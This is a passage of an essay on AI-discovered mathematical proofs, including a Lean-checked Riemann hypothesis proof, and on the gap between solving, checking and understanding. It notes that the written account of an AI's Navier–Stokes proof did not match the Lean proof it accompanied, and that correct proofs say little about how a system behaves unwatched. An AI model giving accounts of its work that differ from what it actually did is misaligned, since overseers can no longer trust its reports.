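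The code also depends directly only on Mathlib, so it has to prove any known theorem that Mathlib lacks, where a paper would cite it. This may account for many of the lines. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) reports that the number theorist Filippo Nuccio thinks the argument draws on most of the number theory of the last 50 years. A specialist who already knows that theory would need a much shorter explanation than anyone else, but no one has written one yet, so its length is unknown.

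In October 2026, Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* reported that human experts had already made sense of an AI proof of a weaker version of the hypothesis.

### Bad writing and unfaithful translations

Some machine proofs are hard to read simply because they are badly written. In October 2026, OpenAI released hundreds of results, including a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns how hard it is to find approximate solutions to many problems. Aaronson (2026), in *The Mathocalypse*, quotes his wife, the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years. She found much of the paper unclear and complained that it cited earlier work without discussing it. Computational Complexity's *AI, Math, the document-drop. Non-Tech Thoughts* (2026) recounts that Fortnow later asked Claude for a better version and got one.

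A readable version can have the opposite fault and explain a different argument from the one the computer checked. Torres describes a paper by Alexander Bastounis, Fabian Circelli and Anders Hansen, which showed that the Lean proof in OpenAI's solution of the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow, does not correspond to the written proof. The Lean certificate therefore doesn't guarantee that the written argument is right. Fluent but false descriptions of a language model's activations have the same weakness, except that in mathematics a careful reader can check the written argument directly.

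Careful reading also does not guarantee that a proof is correct. On the day Alpöge released his code, Ravi Vakil of Stanford posted Alessandro Masullo's 940-page draft proof of the generalised Riemann hypothesis, written without AI. Another mathematician had been reading the draft for months. About eight hours after posting it, Vakil added that several people had used AI models to find problems in it.

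### Solving and understanding

In *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (September 2026), Terence Tao and 24 other Fields Medalists objected to AI companies' use of famous problems as benchmarks. They accepted that AI can now solve major problems, but said that solving them is only a proxy for the real goal of understanding. The Riemann proof illustrates their point, because mathematicians learned that the hypothesis is true before anyone could explain why.

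This gap need not be permanent. A proof can be extremely hard to find and still easy to understand. Hao Huang's 2019 proof of the sensitivity conjecture, another statement about functions of bits, is a human example. Aaronson estimates in *Sensitivity Conjecture resolved* that finding it was hundreds of thousands or millions of times harder than fully understanding it. So people may be able to follow a proof even if only a machine could find it. The more immediate problem may be time. If AI systems produce hundreds of proofs in a day and each takes experts weeks to work through, people will fall behind even if they could understand every one.

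Even a proof that people fully understand explains only why the result is true. Aaronson doesn't know how much of the discovery came from Physical Superintelligence's surrounding software and how much from the Anthropic model. MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026) reports that Alpöge wrote a separate account in which he describes guiding the search and credits Claude with a crucial suggestion late in the argument. The proof doesn't explain what led Claude to make that suggestion.

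Mathematicians can accept a machine-written proof they don't fully understand, because they can check it without trusting the system that found it. Such checks don't help an inspector predict what the same system will do next week, since even a thousand correct proofs give little information about how it behaves when nobody asks for a proof.

### Decisions that have no proof

Mathematics is also a favourable case because the question is exact. People had to agree on a formal statement of the Riemann hypothesis before checking the proof could mean anything. Some other questions can also be stated formally, such as whether a timetable avoids clashes or a chess sacrifice forces mate. But AlphaZero's bishop manoeuvre led to a better position without forcing mate, and there was no such proof that a player could use. Nobody has a formal statement of "this system is safe to release" that experts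 accept as correct.

A proof of correctness is the wrong thing to ask for in many decisions. A lender cannot prove that an applicant will repay, because repayment depends on future events. This limit has nothing to do with Gödel's incompleteness theorems or the lender's intelligence. Yampolskiy's ideal would make such decisions unexplainable even when a person makes them for simple reasons. For example, a doctor who prescribes a drug because it helped 80% of similar patients can explain the choice in one sentence, but no one could prove that the drug will help this patient.
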